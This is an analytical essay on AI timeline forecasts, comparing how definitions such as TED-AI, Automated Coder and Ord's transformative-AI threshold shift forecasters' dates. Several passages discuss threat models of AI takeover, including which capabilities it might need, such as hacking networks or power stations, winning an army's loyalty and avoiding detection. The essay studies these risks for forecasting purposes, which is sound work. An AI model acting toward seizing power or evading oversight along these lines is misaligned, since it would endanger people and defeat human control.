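AI may already have crossed the threshold under looser definitions, as the February 2026 article in *Nature* argued about AGI. This view is reasonable if AGI means AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Current models can write software, translate between dozens of languages and prove new theorems, and hardly anyone can do all three. No individual could do 95% of remote jobs either, so that seems too strict a test of whether AI is as capable as a human.

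But an employer needs someone who can do a particular job reliably for months, not someone who can do every job, and AI still often falls short of that reliability. Current systems therefore arguably count as AGI in the article's sense, but don't meet the standard for TED-AI, "powerful AI" or any economic threshold.

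## Whether the thresholds are crossed at the same time

How much the choice of definition matters depends mostly on how many years separate the thresholds. If AI becomes able to take over, doubles the rate of scientific progress and makes half of all people unemployable within the same two years, switching definitions would move a forecast by two years at most. New evidence often moves forecasts further than that. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, for example, moved by at least two years between April 2025 and January 2026. But if the thresholds are twenty years apart, two people who agree about everything AI will do could give dates twenty years apart, and hardly any new evidence would move their forecasts as much.

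The order also matters. If mass unemployment came several years before takeover capability, governments would have an unmistakable warning and some time to act on it. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that unemployment might even make slowing AI down a vote-winner. If takeover capability came first, governments would not get that warning.

### An argument that the lag must be short

The LessWrong reader who wanted three separate probability distributions had at first expected takeover capability to come last. Commenting on Ord's essay for Forethought, the reader wrote that AI would probably double the rate of progress first, then make half of all people permanently unemployable, and only years later become able to take over. The reader was very unsure about this order and thought takeover capability might come before either of the others.

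Another commenter, Kaarel, replied that a world like this could hardly exist for long:

1. Suppose AI has made more than half of people unemployable and more than doubled the rate of progress. Unless strong regulation prevents it, a huge number of AI systems will also be doing AI research, and they will probably do the conceptual work on algorithms more than 100 times faster than people do now.
2. Ten years of thinking by human AI researchers, followed by a month of training, would be enough to get from AI as good as the top humans to AI that is wildly superhuman. Kaarel guessed that even one year of thinking would do.
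3. At 100 times the speed, ten years of thinking takes about five weeks. With the month of training, superintelligence arrives in a little over two months.

Kaarel meant that a world with both effects but no superintelligence is incoherent, so anyone who forecasts several years of it has probably made a mistake. Kaarel was not predicting what would follow mass unemployment.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If AI did the thinking only ten times faster than people, and superintelligence required twenty years of thinking at human speed, the lag would still be about two years. It would be a decade or more only if something stopped the extra thinking from helping, or if AI could replace half of all people without being much good at research.

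### Whether a shortage of chips would hold research back

One commenter expected the AI researchers to use up the easy and moderately difficult ideas that worked on existing chips, then get stuck until factories produced a new generation. Kaarel thought those ideas would be enough to reach superintelligence.

Both drew on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Kaarel took one example from it, the cost of training a small language model to a fixed standard, which fell 600-fold in seven years. Better hardware accounted for a factor of 6 and everything else for a factor of 100. If methods kept cutting the cost 100-fold every seven years, ten years of progress would cut it about 700-fold. Byrnes leaves out ideas for doing something different rather than doing the same thing more cheaply. Kaarel thought these could matter a great deal, and gave the example of AI that sets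 itself useful problems to practise on. Kaarel accepted, though, that squeezing a decade of thinking into weeks would leave less time for experiments.

Byrnes's history also gives the hardware objection some support. In 2017 and 2018 developers replaced an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with computing power. In 2022 developers corrected a mistake in how they balanced the size of a model against the amount of training data. Byrnes suspects that the correction took years partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs were huge. If so, a thousand extra researchers with small computers might not have noticed it either.

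If labour and computing power matter equally, as in one version of Cotra's model, a hundred times the labour makes software improve ten times as fast. Ten years of improvement then takes one year, which is much longer than five weeks but still a short lag. A commenter on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* says a stronger view is reasonably common, that computing power limits progress so much that even far more labour would hardly make algorithms improve faster. The commenter finds this plausible but somewhat unlikely.

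On the stronger view, the thresholds could be decades apart, because computing power may soon grow more slowly. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power used in training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Growth that took about six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. If getting from one threshold to the next required three more years of growth at the recent pace, it would take roughly nine to twelve years at the slower one.

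However, if AI had already doubled the rate of technological progress, chipmaking would probably improve too. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland says that automating hardware design and production takes longer than automating software research, but might make a substantial difference within a year. A lag of several decades therefore seems more likely after an early threshold, such as AI doing half of today's office tasks, than after AI has transformed most of the economy.

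### How capable AI must be to make people unemployable

The first reader doubted that AI able to replace half of all people would necessarily speed up AI research a hundredfold. If 60% of people are unemployable, the other 40% must still be able to do something that AI can't. That could be physical work, if robots are clumsy, but the reader thought it more likely that AI would still be bad at some kinds of thinking, and AI research might depend on those kinds.

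The reader imagined a world where robots and improved language models did every routine task that could be automated, while a minority of people coordinated the machines. Such a world might last at least a few years. The reader called it "Moravec-ian", after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that tasks that are hard for people are often easy to automate, and vice versa.

Kaarel asked whether the reader meant that AI had automated half of today's *jobs* or that half of all *people* were no longer worth employing. Machines have probably done the first several times in history, but never the second. The reader meant the second, that half of people couldn't do any work somebody would pay a meaningful amount for, but conceded that AI might have to be much closer to human ability in every respect for that to happen. The reader then edited the original comment to say "find it plausible"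 instead of "expect" that takeover capability would come years later.

Karnofsky gives a good reason for that change in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*. If self-driving trucks replaced more than three million American drivers, the drivers would find other jobs, as people replaced by machines have done for centuries. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every task anybody pays for, including looking after people who want human company, doing intricate work by hand and interviewing neighbours for a survey. These jobs might even pay well, because automation elsewhere would give people more money to spend on them.

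Karnofsky concludes that AI that can do everything the least skilled 10% of people can do might need human-level language, logic, motor control and social skills. He thinks AI that can automate science could come soon after, and has a solid chance of coming first, because scientific work may not require the same dexterity or social skill.

If "permanently unemployable" is meant literally, AI will probably cross that threshold late, and Kaarel is right that takeover capability is unlikely to come years afterwards. The argument is much weaker if AI has only taken over half of today's jobs, or if good research tools have doubled the rate of progress, because neither requires AI that can do AI research by itself. Kaarel's exception for strong regulation could also matter, because a country with half its people out of work might well vote to stop AI research while keeping the AI it already had.

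### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson modelled a similar transition in 2023. It starts when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and ends when AI can do 100% of them, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*. He thought the transition was equally likely to take more or less than three years.

The model divides research on AI software and chips into many tasks. The number of tasks AI can do depends on its *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the research, which improves the software and chips and so raises effective compute further.

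Davidson gave a rougher version of the argument using brain size. Companies were training AI with a "brain" three times larger every year, counting both better algorithms and more computing power, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. He expected the growth to speed up to five or ten times a year once AI was doing more of the research. If AI needs a brain 30 times larger to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, growing threefold a year would take just over three years. If the brain grows threefold in the first year, fivefold in the second and tenfold in the third, it takes about two years and four months.

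Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work. By the time it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it might be able to do 40% or 50% of those in AI R&D. AI researchers understand their own work, so they know where AI would help. They don't need to find customers for it, and much of their work is writing code. A company that pays an engineer $500,000 a year also gains a lot by doubling that engineer's output.

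With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 for AGI. But computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is little evidence for or against his estimate of a three-year transition. The length of the transition depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of tasks to 100%, and nobody can measure that until AI gets there. Brain size is weak evidence about how much is needed, since elephants have larger brains than humans.

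Davidson's transition starts and ends at capability thresholds, so his three years don't include the time businesses need to adopt AI. He thought AI might already be improving "at a blistering pace" by the time it had a big economic impact. AI able to take over could therefore arrive while AI's effects on employment were still modest.

Lifland's more recent estimates, from the end of 2025, allow for a longer gap. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of an Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would come within three years, leaving a 40% chance that it would take longer or never happen. In the AI Futures Project's model, the fastest transitions usually happen when AI's judgement about which experiments to run improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In other simulations the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only once more computing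 power is available.

### Why takeover capability might come first

An AI company can start using a new model on its own computers as soon as training ends. If it has enough chips, it could have a hundred thousand copies doing research the next day. A hospital that wants to use the same model has to test it, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes how inertia, regulation and entrenched interests slow adoption in the wider economy, while there are few barriers inside AI companies. If research inside those companies is enough to produce AI that could take over, such AI could exist while most hospitals were still running trials.

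But quick adoption doesn't guarantee quick progress. The same essay describes a future in which AI companies use AI for everything they can, but this makes only a limited difference because AI doesn't produce the conceptual breakthroughs they need.

*Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and cites the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. Once somebody finds it, a much more powerful kind of AI that needs much less computing power would suddenly appear in an unprepared world. Kaarel also takes seriously a version in which the first AI that can really learn new fields for itself becomes wildly superhuman during a single training run. AI could then take over before it had much effect on jobs or science. The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, but not that one discovery would be enough to achieve it or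 that the result would be far beyond human ability.

Slow adoption of AI would certainly delay mass unemployment, but it could either delay takeover capability or bring it forward. An AI confined to a data centre has fewer ways to seize power than one that already runs factories and military drones. But banks and power companies that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to use it to fix their security flaws, which would make a takeover easier.

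AI is less likely to become capable of takeover before it doubles the rate of scientific progress than before it causes mass unemployment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI merely able to replace human researchers could produce a century of progress in a decade. If so, doubling the rate of progress shouldn't require superintelligence. But the doubling might come after takeover capability, because laboratory experiments take time and an AI may only need to be good enough at a few things to take over.

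### Why the lags might be long

In his July interview, Ord listed "assuming capabilities arrive together" as one of the mistakes people make about timelines. He argued that even a superintelligent system might not be able to do most senior jobs at first. He compared it to a bright university graduate who may be cleverer than everybody at a company but still has to start in a junior role. To run Apple or become a partner in a law firm, people need to understand how the organisation works and to have lived through conflicts, mistakes and unusual situations. Ord thought the lag between superintelligence and competence at senior level could range from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

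AI could shorten this by pooling the experience of many copies. A thousand copies working in customer service could see more complaints in a week than one person sees in a career. They could also learn more from each example, or practise in simulations. But more copies don't help much when a job depends on events that come once a decade, such as recessions, because the copies can't experience one until it happens.

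Trial and error is also harder outside mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Ord gives the example of an AI learning to run a café profitably. If it learned the way AI now learns mathematics, it would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés.

The upper end of Ord's range seems too long for most jobs. Lawyers become partners after working through only one or two recessions, and an AI could read detailed accounts of all the others. It also doesn't have to be as good as the best partner to replace an average one. But clients may want to see a track record before they trust an AI with an important case, and building one takes time however clever the AI is.

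Experience probably matters less for some ways of taking over than for others. An AI that tries to break into a computer network quickly finds out whether it has succeeded, and it can practise on copies of the same software thousands of times. Winning an army's loyalty, like running Apple, offers slower feedback and fewer chances to practise. So if Ord is right about experience, a takeover that relied on hacking could become possible long before AI could replace most managers, while one that relied on politics might not become possible until about the time AI could replace them.

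Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect lags for a different reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They still expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones.

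On this view, capability thresholds could come many years before effect thresholds. Once AI can do most of a hospital's administrative work, the hospital might still need three years to connect its records, another three to change how its departments work together, and several more to reduce its staff.

New companies could speed up the adoption of AI, because they can organise themselves around it from the start and take customers from older companies. That is easier in advertising than in medicine or law, where a newcomer needs licences and trust. AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption, since they can reorganise their own research without waiting for anyone else. Slow institutions are therefore a strong reason to expect mass unemployment and faster economic growth to come late, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of takeover capability.

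### What would show which order is right

Each order should look different in the years before the thresholds:

| What happens | What people would see beforehand |
|---|---|
| AI crosses all the thresholds within a year or two | Each improvement in AI takes less time than the last, even without many more chips, and AI gets better at open-ended work as quickly as at coding |
| Takeover capability comes first | AI companies' private models pull far ahead of the ones they sell and succeed in tests of hacking, persuasion and avoiding detection, while employment hardly changes |
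| Doubled progress comes first | Experts in many fields say that a year's advances would once have taken nearly two, but AI still needs people to choose the problems and fails at long plans of its own |
| Mass unemployability comes first | Unemployment rises for years and retraining doesn't help, but AI companies still rely on human researchers and their models improve no faster than before |
| The thresholds are decades apart | AI does nearly all of the research at a leading company, but its models improve only when new chips arrive |

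The evidence from late 2026 is closest to what we would see if takeover capability were coming first. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's have broken into a network that the UK government's specialists had designed to be hard to attack. But AI has not caused mass unemployment in any large economy.

But this is also roughly what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect, because coding and hacking are both easy to check and institutions have had little time to change. Watching how AI does at work that is hard to check would help tell the two possibilities apart. If AI companies automate most of their research and their models soon learn to run a café at a profit, the thresholds are probably close together. If the models keep getting better at mathematics and hacking for years but still run cafés at a loss, mass unemployment is probably a long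 way off, though takeover capability might not be, because breaking into a power station doesn't require knowing how to run a café.

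## How far the definition moves medians and intervals

Comparing the dates one person gives for several thresholds at the same time helps isolate the effect of the definition, because the person's expectations about AI stay the same. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland at the AI Futures Project make this fairly easy by publishing dates for several milestones and revising them every few months.

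### One forecaster, several thresholds

These are the two men's medians for an Automated Coder, which could replace an AI company's programmers, and for TED-AI, which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of issue | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, Automated Coder | Lifland, TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 to 27 January 2026 | Late 2029 or 2030 | December 2030 | Early or mid-2032 | January 2035 |
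| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| 10 November 2026 | By the end of 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | By the end of 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Two cells in the top row give a range because the AI Futures Project's April update described the winter forecasts slightly differently from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The update moved both TED-AI medians forward by about 18 months, so the April dates for TED-AI are approximate. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly earlier dates. The November range for TED-AI covers all of that update's authors.

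Switching from the coding milestone to TED-AI, meaning AI that matches the top experts, adds about a year to Kokotajlo's forecast and two and a half to three years to Lifland's. These gaps barely changed between January and April, while new evidence moved all four dates about a year and a half earlier. In January, their TED-AI forecasts were four years apart even though they used the same definition, so the choice of forecaster changed the date more than the choice of milestone did.

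Lifland's gap depends heavily on his judgement. He thinks the group's model is too optimistic about coding, so he puts the Automated Coder about 18 months later than the model does. He also thinks the model's progress after that milestone is too slow, because it leaves out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy, so he puts TED-AI about 18 months earlier than the model does. Without these adjustments, the definition would move his date by about five and a half years instead of two and a half. In April 2025 he used a much simpler method: he added a year to his 2030 median for a similar coding milestone.

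A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update, probably Ryan Greenblatt, at first placed himself between the two men. After checking his numbers, he said he was close to Lifland on both milestones, but expected the Automated Coder somewhat earlier and TED-AI somewhat later. The definition therefore adds more to his forecast than the three years it adds to Lifland's. He also said his views weren't very stable on reflection, so the exact size of the gap may not mean much.

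All of these are capability thresholds, and moving to an effect threshold can add more time. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers how long AGI would take to spread through the economy after it arrives. Its author thinks the gap could be short because AI can do much of the work of its own adoption, such as connecting itself to a company's computer systems and training the staff. He attributes much of the chance that the gap exceeds three years to regulation. One commenter interpreted the essay's central scenario, which has a 50% chance, as AI doing half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI.

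### Why a stricter requirement may add only months

The August update includes a simple model that helps explain why the capability thresholds are so close together. It starts from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. The wait until an Automated Coder is then:

wait = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((required speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

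Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2, the required speed-up was 20, and the doubling time was five months. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

A stricter forecaster who required a speed-up of 40 would wait 26 months instead of 21, and a more lenient one who accepted 10 would wait 16. If the doubling time were two years, the strict and lenient dates would be more than four years apart. The choice of definition therefore matters more to forecasters who expect slow progress.

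This works only for thresholds on the same scale. We cannot work out when hospitals will reorganise, or whether an AI could win an army's loyalty, by counting doublings in programming speed.

### How far dates move when the definition stays the same

The forecasting method can matter more than the threshold. Before it adopted the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project forecast a "superhuman coder", which had to be as productive as a company would be with far more programmers who were also far faster and better than its real ones. One version of its April 2025 model gave January 2027 for this milestone. The December 2025 model, using Lifland's typical settings, gave December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The rest came in roughly equal parts from other revised settings, slower growth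 in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

Kokotajlo's December forecast also depended on his assumption that the length of coding tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially. In the model, plain exponential growth at the same initial pace would have delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth at the faster pace AI had recently shown, doubling about every four months, would have given 2030.

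By November the methods agreed more closely. Lifland and colleagues used several of them to date the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace an AI company's human researchers. Their main model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. The choice of method therefore moved the date of this one milestone by about 16 months, slightly more than the year between Kokotajlo's two milestones in January.

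Long records of one person's forecasts can hide changes in definition. The AI Futures Project charts Kokotajlo's median for AGI from 2018 to 2026 as a single line, but he was forecasting different things at different times. The early figures are rough conversions of his forecasts for AI as intelligent as humans. The November 2020 figure is his date for the point of no return, which he thought could come before AI had much effect on the economy. The November 2023 figure is for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, and the latest is for TED-AI.

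The line drops from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November 2020. Part of the drop may come from the switch to the point of no return, but most of it was probably a real change of mind, since he gave 2029 as his general AI timelines median in August 2021.

### A stricter threshold can't come first

If AI can't cross threshold B without also having crossed threshold A, then B can't arrive before A. For every date *t*, a consistent forecaster must have:

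P(B by *t*) ≤ P(A by *t*)

B's median therefore can't be earlier than A's, and the same is true of every other percentile, such as the 10th or 90th. This rule applies to answers one person gives at the same time, and it is a quick way to catch mistakes.

Kokotajlo's winter forecasts are only just consistent. He gave December 2030 for TED-AI and 2031 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but TED-AI shouldn't come first, because AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should be able to do AI research. The likely explanation is rounding, since December 2030 is close to the start of 2031. If he had meant the middle of 2031, the two dates would conflict.

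The rule can also set limits on missing forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. That milestone requires AI to do the coding as well as choose the experiments, so his median for an Automated Coder could be no later than the end of 2028. In the November update, anyone who gave TED-AI a 65% chance before 2028 had to give the Superhuman AI Researcher at least 65%. Anyone who gave TED-AI only 35%, but thought the Superhuman AI Researcher more likely than not before 2028, had to give at least a 15% chance that the AI researcher would exist at the end of 2027 and TED-AI would not.

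The same check casts doubt on some press reports. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence. That can't have been Lifland's median, because he didn't expect AI even to match the top experts until January 2035. The group complained in January that other newspapers had treated the model's default result, which used Lifland's typical settings, as Kokotajlo's own view. The 2034 date probably came from that default result too. A single run with typical settings can differ from the median of thousands of runs with varied settings, and neither man simply adopts the model's result.

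It isn't always obvious whether one threshold includes another. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about "weakly general" AI and another about general AI. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well at school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To count as general, AI must pass a two-hour Turing test, score highly on academic and programming questions, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

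The stronger question leaves out the weaker one's video game, so in principle a system could build the car without ever having learned to play. Forecasters should still expect weakly general AI to come first, but they can consistently leave a small chance of the reverse. In 2020, Lifland's median for the weaker question was 2041, and he thinks his date for AGI was probably later.

### The survey of AI researchers

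The most striking failure of the rule comes from a group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could outdo human workers at every task and, separately, in every occupation. For both questions, they told respondents to think about what was feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to serve on a jury.

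| | Every task, 2022 survey | Every task, 2023 survey | Every occupation, 2022 survey | Every occupation, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance by | 2060 | 2047 | 2164 | 2116 |

Since every occupation consists of tasks, a consistent forecaster who gives machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 must give them at least a 50% chance of doing every occupation by then. The combined forecast for occupations didn't reach 50% until 69 years later.

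Averaging people who disagree can't alone produce the contradiction, because if every respondent followed the rule, the average of their probabilities would follow it too. Some respondents might have thought an occupation involved more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong. That would be a real difference of definition, but it is hard to see how it could explain a 69-year gap when the question is about what machines could do.

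Most of the gap is therefore probably a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently depending on how the question directs their attention. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions another framing effect in the same survey. Researchers gave very different forecasts for exactly the same milestone depending on whether they had to estimate the probability that AI would reach it by a given year, or name the year by which AI would have a given probability of reaching it.

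The gap was also much smaller at the early end. The combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of them doing every occupation by 2037, a gap of ten years compared with 69 between the medians.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. A change that large in one year suggests that the researchers' late dates were never very firm. ChatGPT's release between the surveys gave them good reason to revise their forecasts, but one year of developments can't have brought the last occupation 48 years closer and the last task only 13.

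### Why later milestones have wider intervals

One reader of Ord's essay pointed out that the AI Futures Project's forecasts for superintelligence are even less certain than its forecasts for TED-AI. By the reader's calculation, Kokotajlo's 80% interval was 168 years wide and Lifland's was 137. These are the intervals beside the ones the two men gave for earlier milestones:

| Forecaster and milestone | 10% chance by | 90% chance by | Width |
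|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Mid-2027 | 2085 | About 57 years |
| Lifland, superintelligence | 2028 | 2165 | 137 years |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | 2027 | After 2050 | More than 23 years |
| Kokotajlo, superintelligence | 2027 | 2195 | 168 years |

No single number can describe how the definition changes Lifland's forecast. Switching from the Automated Coder to superintelligence moves his 10% mark about half a year later and his 90% mark 80 years later. His median for TED-AI, which lies between those milestones, is only two and a half years later than his median for the Automated Coder. These dates are consistent with the rule that a stricter threshold can't be reached before a looser one.

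The intervals widen because the forecaster adds an uncertain lag to a date that is already uncertain. Suppose an Automated Coder will arrive in either 2028 or 2034, and superintelligence will follow either one year or ten years later. Superintelligence could then arrive in 2029, 2035, 2038 or 2044, a range of 15 years compared with six for the Automated Coder.

How much the range widens depends on whether the two uncertainties are linked. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival tends to go with a fast transition. If early arrival always meant a fast transition and late arrival a slow one, the example would leave only 2029 and 2044. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was right. He suspected that if the Automated Coder came late, companies would by then have so much computing power that superintelligence would follow extremely quickly. If early arrival always meant a slow transition and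 late arrival a fast one, the possible dates would be 2038 and 2035, and the range would shrink to three years, half its original width.

For his own forecast in August, Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, gave each simulation a maximum lag from Automated Coder to TED-AI, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He added the limits because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip production. Since three of the four options are limits of ten years or less, a very late TED-AI usually requires a very late Automated Coder. He also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of the simulations to allow for delays the model might have missed.

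The 168 years shouldn't carry much weight, though, because a small change in a forecaster's probabilities can move the 90% mark by decades. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has an 88% chance of arriving by 2060 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195. The 90% mark falls in 2195, but raising the 88% to 90% would move it to 2060.

In December, Kokotajlo wrote that there was still, say, a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. If he meant TED-AI, its 90% mark would have to fall before 2050, but Ord reads his published graph as putting it after 2050. He may have meant an easier milestone, since his group uses "AGI" loosely for several. A difference of a few percentage points between two milestones' probabilities would be enough to put one 90% mark before 2050 and the other well after it.

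A forecaster with a very late 90% mark can also have a clear view of the near term. The same winter forecast, as Ord divides it up, gave a 63% chance that TED-AI would arrive by January 2033. Kokotajlo expects fast progress but can imagine a few ways for it to stall, and stricter milestones give it more chances to do so.

### How much of the gap between 2038 and 2030 comes from the definition

Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI is between seven and eight years later than Kokotajlo's December 2030 for TED-AI. Both forecasts date from early 2026, so neither man had months of extra evidence. The gap varies a good deal along the distributions:

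| | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Ord, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 50% chance by | December 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% chance by | After 2050 | About 2126 |

A two-year lag from TED-AI to Ord's threshold could explain the difference between the 10% marks, but only about a quarter of the difference between the medians.

To isolate the definition's effect, we would need Kokotajlo's forecast for Ord's event, which requires both takeover capability and a doubling of the rate of progress. His other forecasts give some idea of what he might say. He wrote that his views on the speed of the transition were much like those of Lifland, who gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years. TED-AI comes between those two milestones. If superintelligence could take over and would quickly double the rate of progress, Kokotajlo's median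 for Ord's event might be one to three years later than his median for TED-AI, at around 2032 or 2033. That would leave a gap of at least five years.

Ord's own beliefs could reduce the definition's effect or even reverse it. TED-AI must match top experts at virtually everything, including the senior jobs that Ord thinks even a superintelligent system might take years to learn. An AI might be able to take over and double the rate of progress before it could do those jobs. If so, Ord's median for TED-AI would be later than 2038, and his real disagreement with Kokotajlo would be larger than eight years.

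The probabilities also make it hard to attribute the whole gap to the definition. Kokotajlo put the chance of TED-AI arriving by January 2033 at 63%. Ord's forecast implies about a 28% chance of transformative AI by then, assuming that the probability rises steadily between 2031 and 2038. If the definition explained the whole gap, AI would still be short of Ord's threshold in January 2033 in more than half of the futures where it had matched the top experts by then. Lags of several years would have to be common, and Kokotajlo doesn't expect them to be.

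Some of the remaining gap may come from different assumptions about politics. Ord includes the possibility that governments ban the technology. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it hadn't been clear whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and it now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If Ord's forecast includes a 10% chance of a lasting ban, removing it would move his median to the date when his present forecast reaches 45%, a little over a year before 2038. This difference in assumptions would remain even if both forecasts used the same threshold.

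Deference to other experts may account for more. Ord deliberately widens his forecast to allow for experts who disagree with him, while Kokotajlo relies mainly on a detailed model and his own intuitions. Another reader of Ord's essay, who gave AI research a 50% chance of being fully automated within five years, said that deferring to other experts made the forecast a bit wider and its median later. Two people who found the same arguments equally convincing could therefore publish different medians because one gave more weight to other people's views.

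If the definition accounts for three years of the gap and a possible ban for one, at least three years must come from deference or from different expectations about progress. Ord's reasons for doubting that AGI will come soon, such as slower growth in computing power and a shortage of new training data, suggest that different expectations explain a good part of those remaining years.

The gap has widened since then, though neither side has changed its definition. Kokotajlo's group now thinks TED-AI is roughly as likely as not to arrive before 2028, about ten years before Ord's median. Ord last repeated his date in July, before METR published the assessment that did most to change the group's mind.

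## Comparing forecasts that use different definitions

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns readers to check that two forecasts are about the same thing before comparing them, and he promises to give the definition behind each forecast he quotes. He mostly does, but when he divides Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI by US presidential term, he describes the result as the chance of *transformative AI*. He gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later.

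Ord argued that planners shouldn't treat the most likely term as certain, and that is right whichever definition they use. But the percentages depend on the definition. If AI always met Ord's definition exactly four years after it became TED-AI, each percentage would move one term later, and the chance in the current term would fall from 28% to zero. If AI could take over and double the rate of progress before it matched the top experts at everything, 28% would be too low. A policymaker who read only that passage would think Kokotajlo had given a better than 1 in 4 chance of AI meeting Ord's definition by January 2029, but he hadn't.

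### Other comparisons that mislead

Ord illustrates the range of expert opinion with Dario Amodei and Ege Erdil, a forecaster who expects slower progress. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord gives both definitions, but the 18-year gap probably overstates their disagreement. Amodei described what AI would be able to do, while full automation might also require companies to use it. Amodei also gave his most likely date, which usually comes before the median.

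A better comparison in the same essay uses forecasts from 2023, when Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil answered the same question about AI able to replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, so they did disagree, although their distributions overlapped a good deal.

One person's dates can mislead in the same way if the question changes, as it did when Wiblin switched from talking about AGI to AI's self-improvement. Suppose someone said "2032" in 2024, meaning AGI, and says "2029" today, meaning self-improvement. Listeners will think her timelines have shortened by three years, even if she always expected self-improvement in 2029 and AGI in 2032.

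Ord did something similar in his 80,000 Hours interview, where he said that Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of "it" happening within nine months and a 90% chance within 14 years. In the essay, Kokotajlo's 90% mark for TED-AI had been more than 25 years away. Ord said Kokotajlo had recently become more bullish, which may fully explain the change, but because Ord didn't name the milestone, listeners couldn't rule out that "it" was now something easier than TED-AI.

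Forecasts also go out of date. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues contrast a median of 2047 from the large survey of AI researchers with one of about 2033 from the forecasting site Metaculus. The two groups answered different questions at different times, the researchers in autumn 2023 and the Metaculus forecasters in early 2026. The survey's median had moved 13 years earlier in the year to autumn 2023, so more than two years of further progress could account for much of the gap.

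It is just as easy to confuse the spread of a group's medians with the width of one person's forecast. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people working on AI safety and other existential risks, half of the medians for AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037. One commenter thought this understated the uncertainty, because Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence was 168 years wide. Another replied that the two measure different things. If ten people all had a median of 2035 and an 80% interval a century wide, their medians would have no spread.

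### How reviews have handled the problem

Reviewers who compare many forecasts generally know that the definitions differ. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, averaged forecasts in its 2023 literature review. It weighted them by its team members' judgements of how likely each model was to be essentially right, or how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. The forecasts included one from Cotra's model, with a median of 2052 for transformative AI, and one from the group Samotsvety, with a median of 2043 for AGI. Epoch told readers to be extra cautious about the averages because the forecasts were for slightly different things.

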